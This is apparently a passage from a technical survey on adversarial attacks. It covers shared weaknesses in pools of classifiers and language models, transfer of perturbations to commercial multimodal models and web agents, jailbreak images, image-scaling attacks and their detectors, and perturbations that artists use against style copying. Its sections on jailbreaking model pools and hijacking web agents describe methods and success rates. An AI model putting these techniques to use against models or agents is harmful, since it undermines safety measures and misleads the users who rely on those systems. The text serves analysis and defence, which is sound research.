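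The theorem bounds the error from choosing inputs greedily, but not how badly the attack itself might perform. Suppose a fourth input would fool all four models and the attack never finds it. The true SAR is then 0.25, while the search still returns 0.75. Putting α = 0.5 into the formula would account for this, but calculating α requires knowing the best input. There is also no general guarantee on α, because for a single model, an efficient attack with any guaranteed α above zero would always find a failure if one existed, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

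A low estimate is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, because it comes with actual inputs that break the pool. A high estimate could mean that the models have different weaknesses, or only that the attack was poor.

A low SAR also doesn't mean the models always fail together. Khan and colleagues could fool all four of their networks with one perturbation on every image they tried, so SAR at full coverage was 0.25 for those images, the lowest value a pool of four can have. Yet they could also fool any subset of the networks without fooling the rest. SAR reflects the most damaging inputs, and the same pool can have many others that affect only one model.

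### Does shared training create shared weaknesses?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. SAR was highest for the pool that varied architecture as well as training, particularly at a small budget of 0.05 per pixel. They then trained a teacher network, used it to label 240,000 other images of digits, and trained 20 of the varied classifiers on those labels, a process called distillation. SAR at 85% coverage fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed.

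They repeated the test with two pools of language models. One had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and the other had eight models from five developers. They trained each pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they searched for altered versions of 100 harmful requests and counted a model as compromised if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. The table gives the mean number of inputs needed to compromise every model in a pool.

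| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

The total fall was 47% for the pool of six models and 29% for the pool of eight. Most of it came from the second round of training in the pool of six and from the first round in the pool of eight, so neither teacher was consistently worse. After both rounds, a single input could nearly always compromise half of the six models.

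The results suggest that running several models from different developers may offer less protection than you would expect from the number of models, if they have learned from the same source. But the experiment doesn't establish that sharing a teacher caused the fall in SAR. Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour whatever the source, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no control in which each model learned from a different teacher. If SAR fell just as far in such a control, the common source would not explain the fall.

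The scoring makes this hard to untangle. A request scores the maximum when the search never reaches the required coverage, so one resistant model can have a large effect. In the four-model example, suppose D initially resists every input. Full coverage is then impossible, so SAR is 1. If training makes D vulnerable to input 2, SAR drops to 0.5, even though the other three models' failures overlap as before.

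A third pool, of ten small language models, provides some evidence that individual weakening is not the only cause. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. But the two percentages measure different things, and SAR at high coverage depends heavily on the last few models to be fooled, so a small loss of robustness in those models could lower SAR a lot.

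The six-model pool started from base models with no safety training, so the first round had less resistance to remove, which may be why SAR fell so little at that stage. The MNIST result is easier to interpret in this respect, because individual vulnerability stayed nearly constant while SAR fell. However, the MNIST students shared 240,000 training images as well as a teacher, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared labels from that of shared data.

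## When does a perturbation work on a model it was not built on?

The attacks on model pools in the previous section used the gradients of every model in the pool. An attacker who can only send inputs to the target, as with most commercial models, can instead build a perturbation on a surrogate model, one they can inspect, and hope it transfers. Transfer may depend on how well the two models' gradients align, which features they both detect, and how they arrange those features internally.

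### Aligned gradients and smooth losses

Let J be the loss the attacker wants to raise on the target, g_T its gradient, and g_S the corresponding gradient on the surrogate. The attacker moves the image a distance ε in the direction of g_S. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the loss gained on the target is, to first order,

J(x + δ) − J(x) ≈ ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ

An attacker with access to the target would perturb along g_T itself and gain ε‖g_T‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that gain that remains when the perturbation is built on another model.

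The approximation holds only while the target's gradient stays roughly constant. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gain is at least

ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ − ½ L ε²

If ε = 1, ‖g_T‖ = 1 and cos θ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 for a smooth loss with L = 0.1, but it does not guarantee any gain when L = 1. The perturbation may still work then, because the curvature can happen to add to the gain.

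*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses an inequality of this kind to compare two ways of updating a perturbation. The update better aligned with the target's gradient gains more on the target. The difference is a term proportional to the extra alignment and the step size, minus a smoothness term that grows with the square of the step size. The theorem assumes that matching corresponding parts of two pictures produces gradients aligned with the target's, which an attacker can't check on a closed model.

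The gradients of different networks are barely aligned. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine of about 0.006 between the gradients of ImageNet networks during an attack. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero.

Even so small an overlap can explain why adding surrogates helps. Suppose that all gradients have the same length, and that each is the sum of a part common to every model and a part unrelated to the other models. If any two gradients have cosine ρ, the average of K of them has a cosine of

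ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

with the gradient of a new model. The unrelated parts increasingly cancel, while the common part remains. At ρ = 0.006 the cosine is 0.006 with one surrogate, 0.012 with four and 0.025 with 20. It can never exceed √ρ, or about 0.077.

Yang and colleagues' attacks improved in the same way. With a budget of 16/255, perturbations built on four networks fooled eight other models 72.6% of the time on average, and perturbations built on 20 networks did so 93.2% of the time. All 20 surrogates were convolutional networks, but the improvement extended to two transformers, where success rose from 54.7% to 85.5% and from 52.0% to 87.4%. Drawing four of the 20 networks at random for each step gave a success rate of 88.4% for about the same computation as a fixed set of four, probably because the attack's momentum still combines gradients from many networks.

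A single linear step could hardly produce a 93% success rate, though, when the cosine between the source and target gradients is 0.025. These attacks took ten steps, accumulating whatever the gradients had in common, and the target's gradient also changes as the image is perturbed. So gradient alignment at the starting image poorly predicts whether a finished perturbation will transfer.

### Splitting a perturbation into its sources

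He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, tried to separate the common part of a perturbation from the rest. They proposed three sources: the training data, the architecture, and the random starting weights, which they call noise. To isolate the noise-dependent part on CIFAR-10, they did the following:

1. Build a perturbation on one ResNet18.
2. Build another on the average of nine ResNet18s that differ from the first only in their random training run.
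3. Remove from the first perturbation its projection onto the second. The remainder is the noise-dependent part.

The table shows how often each part changed the predicted label (%).

| Perturbation | Original network | Nine retrained networks | Five unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 68.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| Built on the nine | 63.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Noise-dependent part | 60.2 | 19.8 | 20.3 |

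The noise-dependent part kept most of its effect on the original network but lost more than half of it on other networks. Based on the lengths that He and colleagues give, the shared direction accounts for only about 8% of the squared length of the whole perturbation, so most of a perturbation built on one network is specific to that network.

An attacker can shift this balance toward unseen networks with little loss of success on the original one. When He and colleagues gave the two directions equal weight and pushed every pixel to the limit, success on the original network stayed at 69.8%, while success on unseen networks rose from 51.0% to 56.4%. With twice as much weight on the shared direction, success was 68.5% on the original network and 65.2% on unseen networks.

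To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, they built a perturbation on several networks of one architecture and then continued the attack on three other architectures. They call the result the data-dependent part and the remainder the architecture-dependent part. The next table gives success rates (%) on newly trained networks.

| Source architecture | Architecture part, same architecture | Architecture part, others | Data part, same architecture | Data part, others |
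|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.1 | 26.0 | 57.2 | 55.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8 | 26.2 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| SENet18 | 38.6 | 29.8 | 54.8 | 63.8 |

The architecture part worked better on its own architecture, though by less than seven points for ResNet18. The evidence for a data part is weaker than its name suggests, because every network was trained on CIFAR-10. The experiment never varied the data, so "data-dependent" here means common to these four architectures. None of the four architectures was unseen either, since the search started from a perturbation built on one of them and continued on the other three.

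The separation is also approximate. Subtracting 1.2 times the projection, rather than the projection itself, isolated the noise part better. The remaining perturbation had 51.9% success on the original network and 11.3% on the nine others. He and colleagues trained their networks for only ten epochs, so the exact proportions may not carry over to fully trained ones.

### Shared features in superposition

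The decomposition shows that a transferable part exists, but not what it contains. It may contain features that many models learn from similar data. Park and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports this, since a second network could learn to classify ordinary images from patterns in their perturbations.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain why disturbing such features can cause errors, and why the same disturbance may work on several models. They represent each feature as a direction in a network's internal space. A network often has more features than dimensions, a situation called superposition, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. If feature i has strength aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, reading off feature j gives

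aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is interference. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate an unusual combination.

Suppose a network stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.8, 0.6). An input has 1 unit of evidence for A, 0.5 for B and none for C. Its internal vector is (1, 0.5), which gives class scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly answers A.

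Now the attacker adds 0.5 units of evidence for C. The internal vector becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the scores become 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The network outputs B, although A still has the most evidence and the attacker has not changed the evidence for A or B.

The same change fails on a network that stores C as (0.8, −0.6), where the scores are 1.4, 0.2 and 1.0 and the answer stays A. But it succeeds on any network whose three directions are a rotated copy of the first network's, because the scores depend only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them.

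This last point is Stevinson and colleagues' proposition on rotated representations. In their linear network, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ). Rotating every direction by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves this unchanged:

(Qvᵢ)ᵀ(Qvₖ − Qvⱼ) = vᵢᵀQᵀQ(vₖ − vⱼ) = vᵢᵀ(vₖ − vⱼ)

The prediction was tested on small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

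Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks' geometries were by changing which input features tended to be active together in the training data. Features that often occur together interfere more often, so training pushes their directions apart. The table gives results for networks with seven classes and two dimensions, across 45 pairs of training runs for each kind of data.

| Training inputs | Resulting geometry | Transfer rate |
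|---|---|---|
| Independent | Differs from run to run | 5% |
| Active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Active together with their neighbours in a ring | Nearly the same, up to rotation | 98% |

High accuracy alone evidently doesn't make perturbations transfer, since these networks classified over 95% of ordinary inputs correctly. But the experiment can't separate the effect of internal geometry from that of overall behaviour. In these linear networks, the directions that read out the classes approximately match the ones that store them. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation therefore compute nearly the same function, so any attack on the input must affect both in nearly the same way. The experiment does suggest that correlations in shared data might lead separately trained networks to behave alike on unusual inputs.

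Stevinson and colleagues also tested transformer image classifiers with a narrow layer before the final scores. They compared how much an attack pushed each bystander class with what the final layer's geometry predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks were only 58.7% accurate, but networks without a narrow layer showed correlations of up to 0.79 when trained with strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Different training runs also produced similar geometries. These tests support the proposed mechanism, but the transfer rates of 98%, 33% and 5% come from the toy networks.

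Gorton and Lewis (2025) further support the link between superposition and vulnerability in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. On ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders did better on robust networks, as expected if robust networks have less superposition.

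Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, so other shared weaknesses could also produce transfer.

### More surrogates, and two opposite findings from 2024

If transfer depends on what models have in common, building a perturbation on more of them should improve it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with up to 64 ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and seven others as targets. Each attack aimed at one chosen label with a budget of 8/255. The success rate followed

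success = α log K + C

where K is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target model and label. Each doubling therefore added roughly the same number of percentage points. This can't continue indefinitely, since success can't exceed 100%, and Yang and colleagues' results also levelled off as they approached 20 surrogates.

A theorem in the paper gives one reason to expect improvement. If the K surrogates are drawn independently from a population of models, the perturbation's average loss over that population approaches the best achievable loss at a rate of 1/K. Liu and colleagues note that public ImageNet models are not independent draws. The theorem also does not cover targets from a different population.

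They found that simply averaging gradients becomes less effective with many surrogates, because the gradients increasingly cancel. But cancellation can shorten the average without making its direction worse. In the simple model above, the average gets shorter as K grows while its alignment with a new model improves, and its length doesn't affect an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient. The plain momentum attack kept improving with more surrogates, though it did worse than methods designed to find directions common to the models.

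Liu and colleagues then attacked commercial models, using 12 versions of CLIP as surrogates. At 16/255, 99% of GPT-4o's descriptions included the attacker's chosen object when that object was a cat, and 52% did when it was a car. At 8/255, the figures were 58% and 22%.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported almost the opposite in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They tried to build images that would make vision-language models comply with harmful requests, and tested more than 40 models. An image built on eight models together worked on all eight and took about as many steps as an image built on one, but it worked on no model outside the group. This held for three different groups of eight, and it didn't help if the target shared a vision encoder or a language model with the group.

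Perturbations transferred only between closely related models. One test used models that started from identical weights and differed only in having extra training data. A separate model scored the answers on how harmful and helpful they were. An image that scored about 87.5% on the model it was built for raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Images built on a model after one pass through its training data lost most of their effect by the third pass, when the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

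Images built on eight close relatives of a target model scored close to the maximum on every target but one. No image transferred to that model, even when built on eight relatives. It differed from the others in that its connector, the layer that passes image information to the language model, was trained in a separate first stage.

The two sets of results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the attacks had different goals. Liu and colleagues wanted the target model to identify a different object, which a perturbation can achieve by changing what the image encoder detects. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image to change how the language model answers many different requests, so its effect had to persist through both the connector and the language model. Some transferred images do work on vision-language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

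The number of surrogates doesn't explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues saw gains with well under 64, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw no transfer from eight unless the models were closely related. More surrogates help only if they and the target share whatever the attack needs to exploit.

### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer because models learn similar relationships between inputs and outputs, while attacks on internal representations usually fail to transfer because each model represents information in its own way. In their view, image attacks on vision-language models can fail to transfer for the same reason, because an image acts more like a change to the model's internal representations than like ordinary input.

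Their mathematical example uses two models that compute exactly the same function. The first turns x into an internal vector φ(x) and takes its product with a readout vector w. The second stores Q⁻¹φ(x) instead, for some invertible matrix Q, and uses the readout Qᵀw. The two changes cancel, so a perturbation of the input has an identical effect on both:

(Qᵀw) · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

Adding a vector r directly to the internal representation changes the first model's output by w · r and the second's by w · Qr. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the second change is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help. When r is the best vector of its length against the first model, the second change is on average about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the chance that the second change is at least a tenth the size of the first is below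 three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Universal perturbations of the input worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they were built for. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer, but occasionally worked at the first layer, where the networks had diverged least. However, the limits on how much each value could change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, which is very large for an input perturbation if pixels range from 0 to 1.

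In language models, continuous vectors learned on one model and placed before the text rarely worked on other models with the same number of internal dimensions. Vectors learned the same way did transfer consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model, fine-tuned on different datasets for different lengths of time, often with no loss of success.

The similarity measurements help explain the exception. Cosine similarity is a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison of two models' internal vectors for the same text. It was above 0.9 for every pair of the fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs and is unaffected by rotations of either model's vectors. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but also reached 0.99 for some of the independent pairs.

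Two models can have very similar internal geometry, as measured by CKA, and an internal attack built on one can still fail on the other. A vector added inside a model depends on that model's coordinates, so even a rotation between the models can make it fail. This is why Gupta and colleagues' internal attacks needed matching coordinates. A rotation doesn't cause this problem for an attack on the input, because each model converts the input into its own coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues' networks could therefore share attacks despite being rotated copies of each other.

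The explanation works less well for images. Gupta and colleagues built text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. A single attack could succeed from 0% to 100% of the time depending on the target, and tended to do better when the target's language model was related to those it was built on. But earlier image attacks on the same family of models had failed. The connectors in different models turned the same pictures into very different internal vectors. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the connector and optimised the vectors passed to the language model, the attack transferred.

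The connector is therefore a likely cause of the earlier failures, but pixels are still not an internal representation. The first half of the mathematical argument applies to any input, including an image. If two models responded to images in the same way, an image attack would transfer between them perfectly. Liu and colleagues' perturbations changed only pixels, and they transferred to vision-language models. It may be more useful to distinguish effects that different models produce in similar ways, such as recognising a cat, from effects that depend on how a particular connector interacts with a particular language model.

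### Transfer to the systems of 2026

Even when many systems share a vulnerability, one perturbation may not work on all of them. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners for self-driving cars, one based on diffusion and three that choose from a large library of routes. All four score a fixed set of candidate routes and follow the highest-scoring one without a separate safety check. Small changes to one camera image, within a budget of 8/255, made every planner choose worse routes and raised the simulated collision rate to between 25.8% and 50.7%.

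The same attack objective worked on all four planners without retuning, but each perturbation was built using the gradients of the planner under attack. The results show that the method works across planner designs, which is a weaker finding than showing that a perturbation built on one planner works on another.

A perturbation against a web agent, which reads screenshots and clicks on pages, has to work in changing surroundings even when the model stays the same. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, perturbed a single picture on a page, such as a product photo, to make the agent click on it. The picture's position, its neighbours and the label the agent assigns to it can change each time the page loads. An attack that makes the model output one fixed label may therefore select the wrong item.

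Han and colleagues varied all of these while building the perturbation, much as attackers use several surrogates to avoid relying on one. With access to the model's parameters, they got the agent to perform the intended browser action 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack. They report that the perturbations also transfer to models not used in the optimisation, but the 91.9% is a white-box result and is little evidence of how often they transfer.

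The clearest evidence of broad transfer in 2026 comes from attacks that change how a multimodal model describes an image. Jia and colleagues built perturbations on five small public models, including three versions of CLIP, to make one picture resemble another to those models. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the target model's descriptions of the two pictures at 0.5 or higher. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack had an average success rate of 75.0% against six commercial models and 66.7% against five more recent ones tested in August 2026.

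The table compares their attack, IAU-FOA, with an earlier one, MPCAttack, which used the same surrogates and budget.

| Target | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

Attacks succeeded less often on the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic than on the older ones, but more often on the newer models from Google, so newer models were not consistently harder to fool. Success depends on the attack method as well as the surrogates. With the same five surrogates, the better attack nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-5.6-Sol.

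Much of the improvement came from varying the picture's brightness and colour balance while building the perturbation, which keeps the perturbation from depending on details that affect only the surrogates. Without this step, average success on a sample of 100 picture pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Matching local parts of the two pictures mattered about as much. Success on that sample was about ten percentage points higher than on the full set of 1,000 pairs, so the differences between versions of the attack are more informative than the absolute rates.

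Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reached an average success rate of 77.1% on ten frontier models with only three CLIP surrogates. On six of those models, the success rate was 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Adding a fourth surrogate raised the rate at 16/255 only to 82.2%. The fourth was another version of a CLIP design already in the set, so it may have contributed little new.

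Their results also give some support to the idea that similar internal geometry helps. They used CKA to compare two CLIP surrogates with two open vision-language models and found that the best-matching layers were often shortly before the last. When they attacked using several late layers of the surrogates' image encoders instead of only the final one, with the rest of the attack unchanged, average success on six commercial models rose from 60.7% to 71.2%. CKA ignores rotations, which is appropriate for attacks on pixels. But Nie and colleagues could not measure the internal geometry of the commercial models, and using more layers might help by making the perturbation less dependent on any one layer.

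These results suggest that transfer doesn't require a shared architecture, as Yang and colleagues' transfer from convolutional networks to transformers already did. They fit better with the idea that transfer depends on shared features, since the attacks target broad visual content that any model describing pictures has to recognise. They don't establish how closely the models' gradients or internal geometry must match. Outside researchers can't test that on the commercial models because they don't have access to the gradients and internal activity.

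## Does a perturbation survive later processing of the input?

A perturbation that transfers well can still fail if something alters the image before it reaches the model. A camera turns sensor readings into a picture, a website compresses it, and software resizes it to fit the classifier's input. These steps and the model form a pipeline, and a perturbation made for the model's direct input must survive the earlier steps.

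### What processing removes and what it amplifies

Let t stand for the processing, so that the model receives t(x + δ) instead of x + δ. If t is smooth, then for a small perturbation

t(x + δ) ≈ t(x) + Jδ

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of t. The perturbation that reaches the model is therefore Jδ, and any part of δ that J maps to zero is lost.

Suppose the processing halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. If a perturbation raises two pixels in a block by 8/255 and lowers the other two by the same amount, the average stays the same and the perturbation disappears. If it raises all four by 8/255, the average rises by 8/255 too. Perturbations made for single images usually look like fine noise, so resizing tends to average much of them away.

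JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. This rounding can erase a perturbation or enlarge it. Suppose JPEG rounds one strength to the nearest multiple of 20, so an original value of 3 becomes 0. A perturbation that adds 6 is erased, because 9 also rounds to 0. One that adds 8 raises the value to 11, which rounds to 20, so the change grows from 8 to 20.

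Camera processing can also weaken or strengthen a perturbation, since it may include both smoothing, which weakens fine patterns, and sharpening, which strengthens them. The effect of a learned image restorer is harder to predict. Developers train it to turn degraded pictures into plausible clean ones, so it tends to replace unusual fine detail, including a perturbation, with detail typical of its training pictures.

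An attacker who knows t can treat it as the model's first layer, much as an attacker can with a defender's counter-perturbation. If g is the gradient of the loss at the model's own input, the attacker follows Jᵀg instead of g.

### Averaging over the transformations an image might meet

An attacker who doesn't know exactly what will happen to the image can list plausible transformations and raise the average loss over them. With L as the model's loss, the problem is to choose δ within the budget to

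maximise E_t [ L( t(x + δ) ) ]

where E_t is the average over transformations t drawn at random. In practice, the attacker draws a few at each step and averages their gradients. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, credit Athalye and colleagues with an attack that optimised a perturbation under different image augmentations, which several other groups then developed further.

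This robustness uses up budget. Suppose each transformation has its own best direction Jᵀg, all these vectors have length 1, and any two have cosine ρ. If the loss is close to linear and the budget is on Euclidean length, the best perturbation for the average of K transformations has an effect on each of them of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

where 1 is the effect of a perturbation made for that transformation alone. At ρ = 0.25, this is 0.66 for four transformations and falls towards 0.5 as the number grows, so the attacker eventually needs twice the budget for the same effect. Real transformations are less symmetrical than this, and an average can neglect the hardest of them, just as it can neglect the hardest model in a pool.

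### An image that fools one camera and not another

Phan and colleagues tried to exploit this sensitivity to processing. They looked for perturbations that would fool a classifier after one camera's processing but leave its answers unchanged after the other cameras' processing.

They displayed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor, photographed the screen, and added perturbations to the raw sensor data. Four image signal processors then turned the data into colour pictures for a ResNet-101 classifier. Two were commercial chips, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two were simple programs. One program only filled in the colour values that the sensor doesn't record at each pixel (demosaicing), and the other also smoothed the result.

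The chips provide no gradients, so Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each one. An imitation whose pictures looked right still gave gradients too inaccurate for a selective attack. They fixed this by training it further on perturbed versions of the images under attack.

If f is the pipeline under attack, f₁ to f₃ are the others and c is the chosen wrong label, the selective attack minimises

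CE( f(x + δ), c ) + Σ CE( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) )

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term pushes the attacked pipeline towards c, and the sum holds the others at their original answers. The ordinary attack uses only the first term.

| Processor attacked | Ordinary attack: success (%) | Ordinary attack: errors on the other three (%) | Selective attack: success (%) | Selective attack: errors on the other three (%) |
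|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 28.4–39.7 | 92.2 | 0–4.3 |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4 | 14.5–34.3 | 93.8 | 0–4.8 |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3 | 18.9–94.3 | 97.3 | 0–4.7 |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2 | 23.3–40.4 | 98.2 | 0–4.8 |

Even the ordinary attack usually failed when the processing changed, although the classifier stayed the same. The exception was perturbations built for the smoothing program, which caused errors 94.3% of the time without smoothing. Perturbations built without smoothing caused errors only 40.4% of the time when it was added. This is probably because a perturbation that survives smoothing also works without it, while one built without smoothing may contain fine detail that the filter removes.

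Making the attack selective barely reduced its success on the processor under attack. The comparison is also stricter than it looks, because the attack succeeded only if it produced the chosen wrong label, while any wrong label counted as an error on another processor. But the attack spared only processors that were included in its objective, so the results give little evidence of how it would affect a fifth camera.

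Phan and colleagues also targeted a specific lens, this time by perturbing the picture on the monitor. With two different lenses and the same ARM chip, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on the chosen lens, while the error rate on the other stayed below 10%. They allowed a larger perturbation, 0.08, to make up for what was lost between the screen and the sensor.

### When resizing is the weak point

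Some resizing methods ignore most of an image. Nearest-neighbor resizing from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224 pixels, for example, uses only one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the whole resized image, while a person looking at the full-size picture sees mostly unchanged pixels.

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters a picture S so that it turns into another picture, T, when software shrinks it. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ, measured by Euclidean length, that makes every pixel of scale(S + Δ) close to the corresponding pixel of T. The changes to individual pixels can be large, but they go unnoticed because they are sparse.

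Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, this attack doesn't rely on a mistake by the model. The classifier may label T correctly, so adversarial training doesn't protect against it. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) extended the idea to a longer pipeline. Their changes to raw sensor data survive a camera's processing and alter the picture only when it is resized.

A resizing method that gives every pixel equal weight removes the weakness, but it is slower and doesn't reveal attempted attacks. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) therefore tested ways to detect these attacks. For each of seven combinations of image library and resizing method, they used 585 attacked and 585 unaltered ImageNet pictures, half to set the detectors' thresholds and half for testing.

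One kind of detector looks for peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which appear at predictable places because the changed pixels are regularly spaced. Another uses neighbouring pixels to repair the ones that resizing would keep, then measures how much the picture changes. When the attack replaced the entire picture, the best detector of the first kind was 100% accurate and the best of the second kind was 99.8% accurate.

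Small changes were harder to detect. When the attack only added a black square covering 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the resized picture, the best detector's accuracy was 89.8%. Half the test pictures were unaltered, and the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of those, so it must have caught about 81% of the attacks. Most of the other detectors did no better than guessing.

The frequency detectors were also easy to mislead. When Quiring and colleagues added decoy peaks to the spectrum, the detector that had been 100% accurate fell to 62% on whole-picture attacks, and 99% of those attacks still worked, though the decoys made the pictures duller. Detectors that compare pixels should be harder to evade, because the attacker must also change the neighbouring pixels, which makes the attack visible. Quiring and colleagues support this with earlier experiments on the repair filters instead of a new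 attack on their detectors. They acknowledge that spreading a small change across the picture might get past the versions that compare it patch by patch.

### Perturbations that protect artists

Some people use adversarial perturbations for defense rather than attack. Anyone with a few dozen of an artist's pictures can fine-tune an image generator (train it a little further) to imitate that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that artists can use to perturb their pictures before posting them, so that a generator trained on the pictures learns a different style.

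Glaze first makes a copy of the picture x in another style, such as Van Gogh's, keeping the subject and layout. It then perturbs the original until an image encoder, the part of a generator that turns pictures into internal features, gives it features close to the copy's. With Φ as the encoder and x_T as the copy, the tool minimises

‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

LPIPS is a learned estimate of how different the original and perturbed pictures look to a person. The second term penalises only the amount by which LPIPS exceeds the budget p. Because the copy has the same content as the original, the perturbation mostly changes features related to style.

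Making a perturbation like this work is harder than fooling a finished classifier, because the perturbation has to survive whatever a forger does to the picture and then mislead a training process that the forger controls. Averaging over likely transformations helps against processing chosen without regard to the perturbation. But the artist has to act first, so a forger can examine the protected picture and choose the processing and training that weaken the perturbation most.

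In Shan and colleagues' tests with a budget of 0.05, artists rated the protection successful 93.3% of the time. Over 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed would have posted the altered pictures. The protection's success rate stayed above 87% when the forger added noise to the pictures or compressed them before training. It stayed above 85% when the forger also cleaned up the generated pictures with a denoiser or a learned upscaler, which enlarges an image and fills in detail. However, the protection counted as successful if the forger's pictures were poor, and adding noise to the training pictures makes the generated ones noisy too, so the noise itself may account for some of the measured success.

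### The user study

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) cleaned the protected pictures before training, rather than the generated pictures afterwards, and got very different results. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator from 2022, on 18 protected pictures, then used it to generate pictures for ten prompts.

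Paid online raters compared each picture from a generator trained on protected art with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five raters judged each pair for quality and five for style. If protection made no difference, raters would choose the picture based on protected art 50% of the time, and if it worked perfectly, they would almost never choose it. The table shows the average of the quality and style results.

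| Processing before training | Anti-DreamBooth (%) | Glaze (%) | Mist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 26.5 | 14.2 |
| Random noise | 25.9 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 28.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| Random noise, then a learned upscaler | 44.5 | 40.5 | 43.5 |

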